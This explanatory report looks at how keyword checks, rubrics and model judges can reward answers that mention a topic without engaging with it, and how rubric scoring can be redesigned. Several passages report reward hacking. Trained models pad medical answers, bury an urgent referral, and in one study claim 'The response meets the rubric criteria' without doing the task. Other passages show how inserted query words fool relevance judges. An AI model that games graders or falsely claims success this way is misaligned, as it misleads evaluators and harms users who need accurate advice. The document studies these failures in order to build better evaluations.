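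Training can put language models under the same pressure, even if they have no information about the score. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model by having it write several answers to each question and rewarding each answer according to its score on a checklist. The kinds of answer that score higher then become more likely. In one of their examples, an introduction to reinforcement learning earns six points for explaining its key elements, "agent, environment, reward". If a keyword match awarded those points, an answer could earn all six by naming the three terms, and training would favour naming them whether or not the answer explained them. Zhou and colleagues use a model judge instead, which avoids the problem only if the judge does not also reward mere mention.

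### When a keyword check is enough

Keyword checks work when the requirement is about the words themselves. If a leaflet must include an emergency phone number, a program can search for the number. They can also work when people rarely use a phrase for more than one purpose. For example, a response that contains "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" is often a refusal, so researchers have long used such phrases to count how often models refuse dangerous requests.

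*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared keyword matching with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. A program that searched for any of 31 phrases flagged 57 responses as refusals, and the human labelers agreed on 53 of them (93%). But the labelers found 94 refusals in total, so the program missed 41, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. Relying on the program would have put the refusal rate at 28.5% instead of 47%, making the models look much more willing to help than they were. GPT-4o, given the same task, matched the human labels on 94% of the responses, compared with 77.5% for the program.

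A refusal phrase is strong evidence of refusal, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it, the opposite of the informed consent example. The phrase check is therefore good for finding clear refusals but poor for measuring how common refusal is.

A harmful answer can contain a clear refusal phrase. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how models respond to unsafe requests, therefore defines refusal by what a response provides rather than how it is phrased. A response that apologises and then gives the dangerous instructions counts as helping, and one that begins "Sure, here is my response" but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal. Phrase matching had an agreement of 0.37 with 4,400 human labels that followed this definition, and GPT-4o had 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

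The position of a refusal phrase helps show whether a response is a real refusal. In one of their datasets, Kashif and colleagues used a short list of refusal phrases and a minimum length to flag 67 responses, then checked each by hand. Every response that opened with a refusal phrase was a real refusal. Four others were flagged by mistake because they were full answers that used such a phrase later on.

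Simple checks can still fail for trivial reasons. In the researchers' other dataset, the original search pattern missed 20 refusals because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. The model refused requests about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as requests about Americans, but without those 20 refusals the ratio would have been 1.15.

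## Do language model judges also reward mere mention?

A model judge reads the whole answer, so it could in principle distinguish an answer that dismisses informed consent from one that uses it soundly. The most direct tests of this come from web search, where a judge rates how well a passage answers a query. A passage that repeats the query's words without answering it clearly mentions the topic without engaging with it.

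### Query words in search passages

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models available in mid-2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The models labelled 4,222 passages that assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already labelled from 0 to 3. A passage gets a 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, a 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer it, a 2 if it contains some answer, and a 3 if it is dedicated to the query and answers it exactly. The researchers counted 2 and 3 as relevant.

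The assessors found 33% of the passages relevant. With a short, basic prompt, GPT-4 found 53% relevant, Llama 3 70B 63%, and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. The assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's rejections but only 56% of its acceptances. GPT-4o was less lenient. It accepted 32% of the passages, and it wrongly accepted about as many as it wrongly rejected. GPT-4 also accepted only 31% when given a different prompt that asked for an explanation first.

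The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it correctly accepted and 69% for those it correctly rejected. All nine models showed the same pattern, though the gaps were smaller for some.

To test whether the query's words themselves made the difference, the researchers added them to passages that deserved a 0. Some were strings of 100 random words, and others were real passages that both the assessors and the model under test had rejected. The researchers inserted either the whole query at a random point or each of its words separately.

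With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top score of 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. GPT-4o was much less susceptible, especially to nonsense. Most of the other models were susceptible to some degree, and the real passages generally caused more errors than the random words did. However, GPT-4's errors on the real passages were mostly 1s, which are much easier to defend than a 3 for random words, because a passage with the query pasted into it arguably does seem related to the query without answering it.

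Ordinary agreement scores only partly reveal this weakness. Across the combinations of model and prompt, agreement with the assessors had a correlation of −0.68 with the size of the errors on the doctored passages. Judges that agreed more with the assessors were usually harder to fool, but agreement accounted for less than half of the variation in error size. Judges given the basic prompt agreed well with the assessors but were still substantially easier to fool than those given the other two prompts.

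### Do later studies find the same thing?

The closest replication is *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open-weight models. It added one of three sentences to the start of passages that both the assessors and the models had rejected. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence answered the question without using its words, by saying that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. The second presented "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping, which doesn't answer the question. The third was the query itself.

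Gemma 3 4B gave about as much credit for the sentence about word grouping as for the real answer, and gave the top score to most passages that began with the bare query. Qwen 3 8B mostly kept the word-grouping passages at 0, and both it and Mistral 7B were fairly robust to the bare query. Yu and colleagues conclude that judges in general rely heavily on matching words, but the four models differ too much to support such a broad claim.

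They also think the judges undervalued the real answers, which mostly received a 1 or a 2. A 2 seems correct, though, because the scale's wording for that score covers an answer hidden among other material. The study shows that the weakness persists in some small models, but these are far less capable than the strongest judges of 2026.

By contrast, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, concluded that query words were not strongly linked to Llama 3.1 8B's false positives when it judged whole Wikipedia articles. They selected articles that human assessors had rejected but that search systems had ranked in the top 100 for a query. Llama wrongly accepted about 70% of them. The researchers compared the probability of relevance that Llama gave each article with the article's score from BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to articles containing the query's words,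 especially rare ones. The correlations were only 0.26 and 0.28 on the two sets of queries.

This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to. The correlations are weak, but they are positive, as Alaofi and colleagues would have predicted. All the articles had also ranked highly in a search, so most of them probably contained many of the query's words, and that lack of variation would weaken any correlation. Saha and colleagues also did not insert any words, so they measured how often word matching goes with errors in ordinary articles, not whether adding words can cause errors. A judge could make most of its errors on ordinary articles for other reasons and still be easily misled by inserted words.

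The correlation also covers only Llama, because the two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, did not provide probabilities. They wrongly accepted only 17% to 22% of the same group of articles. They were mainly too strict, rejecting 28% to 43% of the articles that people had found relevant.

Saha and colleagues also had models copy out the parts of each relevant article that answered the query. In one set-up, Llama copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases, and the assessors had highlighted only about half of the text it copied. They had highlighted about 60% of the text GPT-4.1 mini copied. A judge can therefore accept the right article without identifying what makes it relevant.

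Some apparent leniency may come from human assessors' mistakes. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) found that GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.23 when it reasoned first, while people's averaged 0.79. They reread the 94 cases where GPT-5.1 gave a 3 and the assessor gave a 0, and agreed with GPT-5.1 in 89. In one of these, the query asked about the difference between two McDonald's burgers, which is that one has a single slice of cheese and the other has two. The assessor had rejected a passage with the correct answer.

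The researchers knew which verdict was GPT-5.1's, and they were sometimes generous to it. For a query asking for an example of a monotonic function, they accepted a passage about a proportion that grew "steadily and monotonically" between elections, which looks more like a word match. Two of the five errors they attributed to GPT-5.1 were also word matches. It had accepted passages about lipopolysaccharides, which biologists abbreviate to LPS, for the query "lps laws definition". Still, most of the 94 cases seem to be real answers that people missed, so a judge's false positives need rereading before anyone attributes them to keyword matching.

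### Wrong credit during training

Judges that mark rubric criteria can also give credit to answers that do too little to meet them, and training a model on their verdicts can make this worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, using a judge's rubric scores as the reward. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

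A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers counted the judge's credit for a criterion as wrong only if all three models rejected it. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of the credit was wrong, weighted by points.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
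|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of new credit, so the 65% does not mean that nearly two thirds of the final score was undeserved. The share can also rise because real improvement slows. Under the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then levelled off, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

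The model trained with the weak judge also eventually got worse on a separate test, HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. Larger models had the problem too. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, the share of wrong new credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

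The reference panel also consists of models, so a "wrong" verdict is one that three other judges disagreed with. The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 100. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports calling it the weaker judge.

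But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, almost the same as the panel. There was therefore little evidence that the panel was closer to the experts' view when it rejected credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given. Some of the 15% to 21% may be disagreement between equally good judges. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues more generally that an evaluation can't measure performance above that of whoever wrote the answer key. A judge that correctly disagrees with the panel will appear mistaken.

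### What the judges accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues classified all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs by what the judge had failed to check. One criterion in their medical rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how three of their categories apply to that criterion.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | Answer that might wrongly earn the credit |
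|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct: the judge accepts one part of a requirement that has several | 32.9% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." |
| Topical alignment: the judge checks the topic but not the claim | 21.1% | "Pregnancy affects the blood in many ways, so doctors monitor it closely." |
| Inferred content: the judge supplies a claim that the answer never makes | 17.9% | "Slightly low haemoglobin is normal in pregnancy." |

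The remaining errors included accepting a recommendation without the required reason, accepting a related concept as equivalent, and accepting a list that was too short.

Topical alignment, which accounts for about a fifth of the errors, comes closest to rewarding mere mention. Some test designers already try to prevent it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, instructs its judge to give no points for bare keywords without a definition or application. Inferred content is almost the opposite problem. The judge can use its own knowledge of the subject to fill in what the writer left out, and so give credit for a point that the answer doesn't mention, whereas a keyword score would require the words to be there.

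Even experts can disagree about whether an answer should get credit for what it implies. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the correct result and reasoned about good faith, but did not name the section of the law that contains the good-faith exception. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 treated the missing section number as decisive. In this case, three model judges credited the reasoning without the expected keyword, taking off a little for the omission.

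The strong judge in the training study made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. However, models also classified the errors. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote a sentence explaining each error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that the judge had been fooled, so it had no opportunity to side with the judge.

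### When the rubric itself rewards mention

Even a judge that never makes these errors can reward mere mention if the rubric requires nothing more. An answer can meet the criterion "discusses treatment options" even if its advice is bad. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of their medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other undesirable content, carried 8.6%.

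Most of the presence-based criteria require more than a keyword. About half of the total weight is on specific claims, like the one about plasma volume, and only 3.3% is on mentioning a topic. But a model can still gain points by adding claims, and it loses few points if some of those claims are wrong or irrelevant.

The model trained with the strong judge seems to have done this. Its medical answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Weighted by points, it went from meeting 27.6% of presence-based criteria to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

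The three panel models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%. The next table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
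| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions, which probably affected the result. They had to rate conciseness separately, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges often favour long answers, as they did in the Stanford medical study, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. The prompt doesn't explain the drop in factual correctness as easily, although models judged that too.

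The results on HealthBench fit the researchers' explanation. Its physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria, and on its questions the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But both the questions and the rubrics differed, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding absence-based criteria to their own rubrics would prevent the decline.

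Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, report more favourable results for training with inexpensive judges. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, and three leading models graded the results. On HealthBench, the 8B model scored 0.45 after training with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open-weight judge, and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. Very weak judges still did harm. One left the smallest Qwen3 model well below its score before training.

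These results don't contradict the large shares of wrong credit found with GPT-4o mini, because a cheap judge in late 2026 can be much better than that model. They also cannot rule out the problem with rubrics, because Plesner and colleagues measured success by rubric scores. In the other study, rubric scores rose even as judges without a rubric came to prefer the original model.

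## How can a rubric be made to score engagement?

A rubric can reward engagement only if it describes something a rater can find in the answer. "Shows an understanding of informed consent" is a poor criterion because two raters can read the same paragraph and reasonably disagree about what its writer understood. "Says whether the patient's agreement covers the second procedure" is better because raters can point to the sentence that says so.

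### A five-level scale

The scale below divides engagement into levels that a rater can observe. The examples use the earlier case of the surgeon who wants to remove a patient's healthy appendix without asking her, during a gallbladder operation she has agreed to.

| Level | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Absent | Neither names nor uses the consideration | "The surgeon should go ahead, as it may save trouble later." |
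| 1. Named | Names it, without a correct account of it | "Informed consent is one issue here." |
| 2. Explained correctly | Says what it requires in general | "Patients must understand and agree to a procedure beforehand." |
| 3. Applied to the case | Uses the facts to draw a conclusion from it | "She agreed to lose her gallbladder, not her appendix, so the surgeon must ask." |
| 4. Weighed | Also says what counts against it, and which matters more here | "Acting now might spare her a second operation, but nothing is urgent, so the surgeon can wait and ask." |

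The rater records the highest level the answer reaches. An answer can reach level 3 without containing the phrase "informed consent", while one that calls consent a formality stays at level 1. Level 4 should be available only when the case has a real competing consideration, or answers will score higher for inventing dilemmas.

The criterion "mentions informed consent" can then become:

"The response says whether the patient's consent to gallbladder surgery covers removing her appendix, and bases its recommendation on this. Using the phrase 'informed consent' is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass. The response fails if the surgeon could follow its advice without asking the patient."

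This sets the pass mark at level 3. A rater who is unsure can cross out the sentences about consent and check whether the remaining text still gives a reason for the recommendation.

Model judges may often miss the exact level. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On four criteria with ordered levels, it chose the reference level 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. On the one yes-or-no criterion, it matched the reference 87% of the time. It may be safer to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each level, though one criterion is too few to generalise from. Graded examples help a little. On 819 yes-or-no decisions about chemistry exam answers, five examples raised the same judge's agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%.

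### What a sum of criteria rewards

Most rubrics add up the points for each criterion, which can undo the benefit of careful wording. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) shows how, starting with a test that involved no training. The researchers took answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how the rubric score changed, in points out of 100. The two right-hand columns give the results for the same edits under two ways of grouping the criteria, which the next part explains.

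| Edit | Criteria summed | Criteria grouped | Grouped and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria were summed, naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more item and get a higher score.

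Rubric criteria can be worded to stop a model from gaining points by merely naming an item, but this doesn't stop it from gaining points by padding. In science, where a criterion might require the answer to derive a threshold energy, naming an item gained nothing (−0.8 points). Adding correct material that nobody had asked for still gained 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine.

The researchers then trained the model, using the summed score as its reward. Coverage, the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, is the kind of score the training was meant to raise, and it rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It is scored on separate criteria from practising physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, and the training did not use them.

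The answers also grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was against burying the referral in a long text.

Summing the scores allows this because each criterion adds a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet and whatever else the answer lacks. Recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding someone to drink fluids takes almost none. If both carry the same weight, the reminder makes up for the missed emergency. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and attributed it to what their rubrics left out. The newer study shows that summing also contributes, since the result changed when only the method of combining scores was changed.

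The size of the fall depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the figures above, and its agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the model that gave the training rewards, showed appropriateness falling by 8.2 points, compared with DeepSeek's 28.1. GPT-5.6 Luna, from a third family, gave lower scores throughout, but its scores for appropriateness also fell by more than half, from 33.7 to 14.4.

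### Criteria that must all hold

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has six criteria worth one point each. Four are about urgency: asking the baby's age, saying that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care, listing warning signs and saying where to go. The other two, fluids and light clothing, are about home care. A long answer that meets every criterion except the one about urgent care scores five, while a short answer that meets all four urgency criteria but ignores home care scores four.

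| Scoring | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of six criteria | 5/6 = 83% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Two groups, each all or nothing | 0 + 2/6 = 33% | 4/6 + 0 = 67% |

The long answer scores higher under the sum, although it omits the advice that could matter most. Grouping reverses the order, because the long answer then earns nothing for the three urgency criteria it meets. Adding the missing advice would raise its score by 17 points under the sum and by 67 under grouping.

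The expected reward for meeting a criterion in a group is proportional to the chance that the answer meets all the others in that group. If a model meets each of the other three urgency criteria half the time, independently, meeting the fourth adds an expected 4/6 × 0.5³ = 0.08, about half the 0.17 it would add under the sum. If the model meets each of them 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds 0.49. The reward therefore encourages a model to meet every criterion in one group rather than a few in each of several groups.

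*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared different rewards by training the same model with each. ProRubric, the method it proposes, has a language model sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as one description.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
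| Grouped criteria, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. The all-or-nothing rule may not be essential, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), as did a single overall score. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

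Most of the loss remained. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can do poorly on one group and make up the points on another. ProRubric's answers also still ran to 9,800 characters. In the edit test, grouping added little penalty for deleting key advice, perhaps because many answers had already failed the relevant group. In science, grouping with the original wording recovered only a small part of the loss. On research questions that need a broad survey, ProRubric scored slightly below the sum (61.1 against 62.9).

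### Criteria for what must not appear

Grouping changes only how the listed criteria are scored. None of the medical criteria forbade a needless test, so the summed rubric did not penalise one. ProRubric therefore ends each description with a failure clause, a condition under which the whole group fails, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness after training from 36.8 to 34.5.

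The researchers also added one fixed criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Appropriateness also rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and from 36.7 to 44.1 when the judge gave one overall score for the whole checklist. Coverage did not fall with the sum or with ProRubric. Part of the gain is to be expected, because the new criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The training judge also applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the failures recorded for the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unwarranted.

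An ordinary negative criterion is weaker than a failure clause because it only subtracts points. A model that loses five points for a dangerous suggestion can earn them back with harmless advice. For engagement, a useful negative criterion would penalise an answer for listing considerations that do not affect its recommendation.

### Asking for quoted evidence

A judge can also be made to show which words it gave credit for. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OPD Before RL* on a model that had learned to claim success. When a task asked for the derivation of a probability distribution, the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave full marks to a response that described a derivation without providing one and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria."

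After 600 training steps, a phrase search flagged about three quarters of the model's 4,096 responses for claims like this. The researchers had the same judge regrade those responses, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for every content criterion it passed. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

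| Stage | Average score for all 4,096 responses |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Nearly all of the drop came from the regrading, and the check on the quotations added little. The new prompt combined a warning with a demand for quotations, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the drop. The score of another model, trained in a way that produced few such claims, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so the judge had not simply become harsher on every model.

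A quoted passage can mention a consideration without engaging with it. For example, a judge could quote "informed consent is a formality here" in support of a criterion about consent. The instruction should therefore ask the judge to quote the sentence that applies the consideration to the case. In a later prompt, Wang and colleagues also told the judge not to give credit for keywords that appear without the required explanation or conclusion.

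### Finding weak criteria before using them

Before any model answers the questions, evaluators can check the rubric for criteria that reward surface features. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, call a rubric hackable if a poor answer could easily get full marks. One of their examples gives five points for at least ten advantages and five for at least ten disadvantages, with no check on relevance. A better rubric for study tips gives a point only for a tip that doesn't repeat another and includes a concrete example of its use.

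To test whether such flaws are detectable, the researchers made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics. For the hackable versions, a model replaced sound criteria with proxies such as keywords, headings or length. GPT-5.5 simulated five experts, who each voted on whether each criterion was essential. Hackable criteria reduced the "essential" votes more than any other flaw did.

A simple classifier used these votes and 16 other measurements to name the flaw. On the 480 versions with half of their criteria damaged, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight flaws and 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 when asked directly. The comparison with Opus favours the classifier, which had measurements from each rubric's undamaged original. Opus saw one rubric at a time and could also answer that nothing was wrong, which it did for only 18% of the sound rubrics.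 Someone checking a new rubric wouldn't have an undamaged original to measure, so the classifier would probably be right less than 75% of the time in everyday use.

The study also found that 10 of the 48 original expert rubrics it could assess tended to give more points to criteria that the simulated experts thought less essential. An answer could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion, meet all the others and still keep 95% of the score on average. So even when the criteria are good, poor weights let an answer make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting others, as in the medical study.

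### One overall score or separate criteria?

The engagement scale treats each consideration separately, but Dev and colleagues found that splitting a rubric usually made judges less accurate. In their single-rubric method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score. They split it in two ways. For essays and harmful requests, a model turned the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using synthetic answers. For the two biology tests, the judge marked one listed item at a time as met or unmet. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

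| Task | GPT-4.1, single | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, single | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| Ordering DNA with software | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

Splitting the rubric into separate items hurt results most on harmful requests, where the experts had in effect judged only whether the model did what it was asked. It helped Haiku on the biology questions, which came with their own lists of up to 22 items. The two smaller GPT models also did slightly better on those questions with separate items, though the differences could be due to chance. All five judges in the study are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

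The best evidence for splitting the score comes from law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, introduced DeCE, which writes criteria for each question from a reference answer. It then gives separate scores for how much of the required content an answer covers and for how accurate and relevant it is. DeCE's scores correlated with experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall score. Experts needed to revise only about 12% of the criteria. According to *Thomson* (2026), which describes the same method, the reference answers came from four legal experts with at least ten years' experience.

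The two studies used different measures of success, correlation and average error, and a method could do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose experts score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge that scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6 correlates perfectly with the experts but has an average error of one point. A judge that scores all four 3.5 has the same average error but cannot tell the answers apart. Average error matters when the score itself has consequences, such as when it is compared with a pass mark, and correlation matters when the aim is to rank answers.

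Another difference is that DeCE drew its criteria from a correct answer to the particular question, while RAND's trees for essays and harmful requests drew theirs from general grading rules. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* reports that DeCE also agreed with the experts more closely than judges that scored several general qualities did. This suggests that much of DeCE's advantage comes from telling the judge what a good answer to the particular question contains, rather than from splitting the judgement into parts.

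The reading can also be split into steps while the final judgment stays whole. In *AutoSCORE* (2025), one model extracts the parts of a student's response that bear on the rubric, and a second uses them to assign the score. On four sets of student responses, this method agreed with human graders better than scoring in a single step, and it helped most with complex rubrics and smaller models. In the medical study, a single overall score for a whole checklist matched ProRubric, which also suggests that a judge can use detailed criteria without adding them up.

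A sensible way to start scoring engagement is to write criteria for the particular case, have the judge find evidence for each, and group criteria that must all be met for an answer to be sound. Separate verdicts on the criteria are also useful when the final score is a single judgment, because they show which considerations an answer failed to use and, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, which criteria the judge applies unreliably. But in their tests, no set of fixes worked for every judge, so the evaluator still has to compare the options on expert-graded answers.

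### What wording cannot fix

A rubric can require an answer to explain a consideration correctly, but the judge needs enough knowledge of the subject to tell whether it does. If the judge makes the same mistake as the writer about the law on consent, it will place the wrong explanation at level 2 or higher. Judges also mark criteria as met when they are not, and some favour their own outputs even when a program could determine the correct verdict.

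Criteria that require more thought may also produce more disagreement. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade AI research reports, the two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth. Changing a criterion from "mentions X" to "weighs X against Y" may therefore make the score more relevant but less consistent. More precise wording can reduce the disagreement, except where raters differ about which consideration should prevail.

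A rubric also cannot stop models from learning to imitate what it rewards. A model that earns points for weighing considerations can learn to add a sentence beginning "on balance" to a conclusion it would have reached anyway, just as the science model learned to announce that it had met the criteria. In the medical study, the fall in appropriateness appeared only on criteria that were not used in training. An evaluator who trains or selects models with a rubric should therefore keep a second set of criteria out of that process and check the answers against it.

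## What does inter-rater reliability measure?

Inter-rater reliability measures how consistently independent raters score the same items. Researchers use it to check whether experts agree well enough to serve as a standard, and then to compare a model judge with those experts. They can calculate it with several statistics, which can give very different values for the same ratings.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

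Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. On MT-Bench, raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if ties are excluded and 33% if they are included.

Chance agreement also rises when one category is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a set of utterances in which 95% are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the utterances (0.95² + 0.05²), so two raters who agreed on 90% would have done slightly worse than chance.

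Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and its denominator is how far it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. To get the chance agreement, one multiplies the two raters' rates of using each category and adds the products.

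A kappa and a percentage published together are not always calculated from the same verdicts. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels on MT-Bench but had a kappa of only 0.51. The percentage leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, and the kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the gap. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting 84.9% for chance would give a kappa of 0.70 with two equally likely verdicts, or 0.77 with three.

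### When one verdict is much more common

In the table below, two raters mark two sets of 100 answers as pass or fail. In each set, they agree on 84 answers, and each rater fails eight that the other passes.

| Set of answers | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly passes | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Evenly mixed | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

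The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 answers in each set. In the lopsided set, each rater passes 90 answers and fails 10, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. In the mixed set, each rater passes 50 and fails 50, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

The raters could be equally skilled in both cases. Two raters who were each right about 91% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would produce the mixed set if half the answers were truly bad, and the lopsided set if only one or two in 100 were. Kappa therefore depends on the sample as well as the raters, so comparing values from samples with different mixes of good and bad answers is risky.

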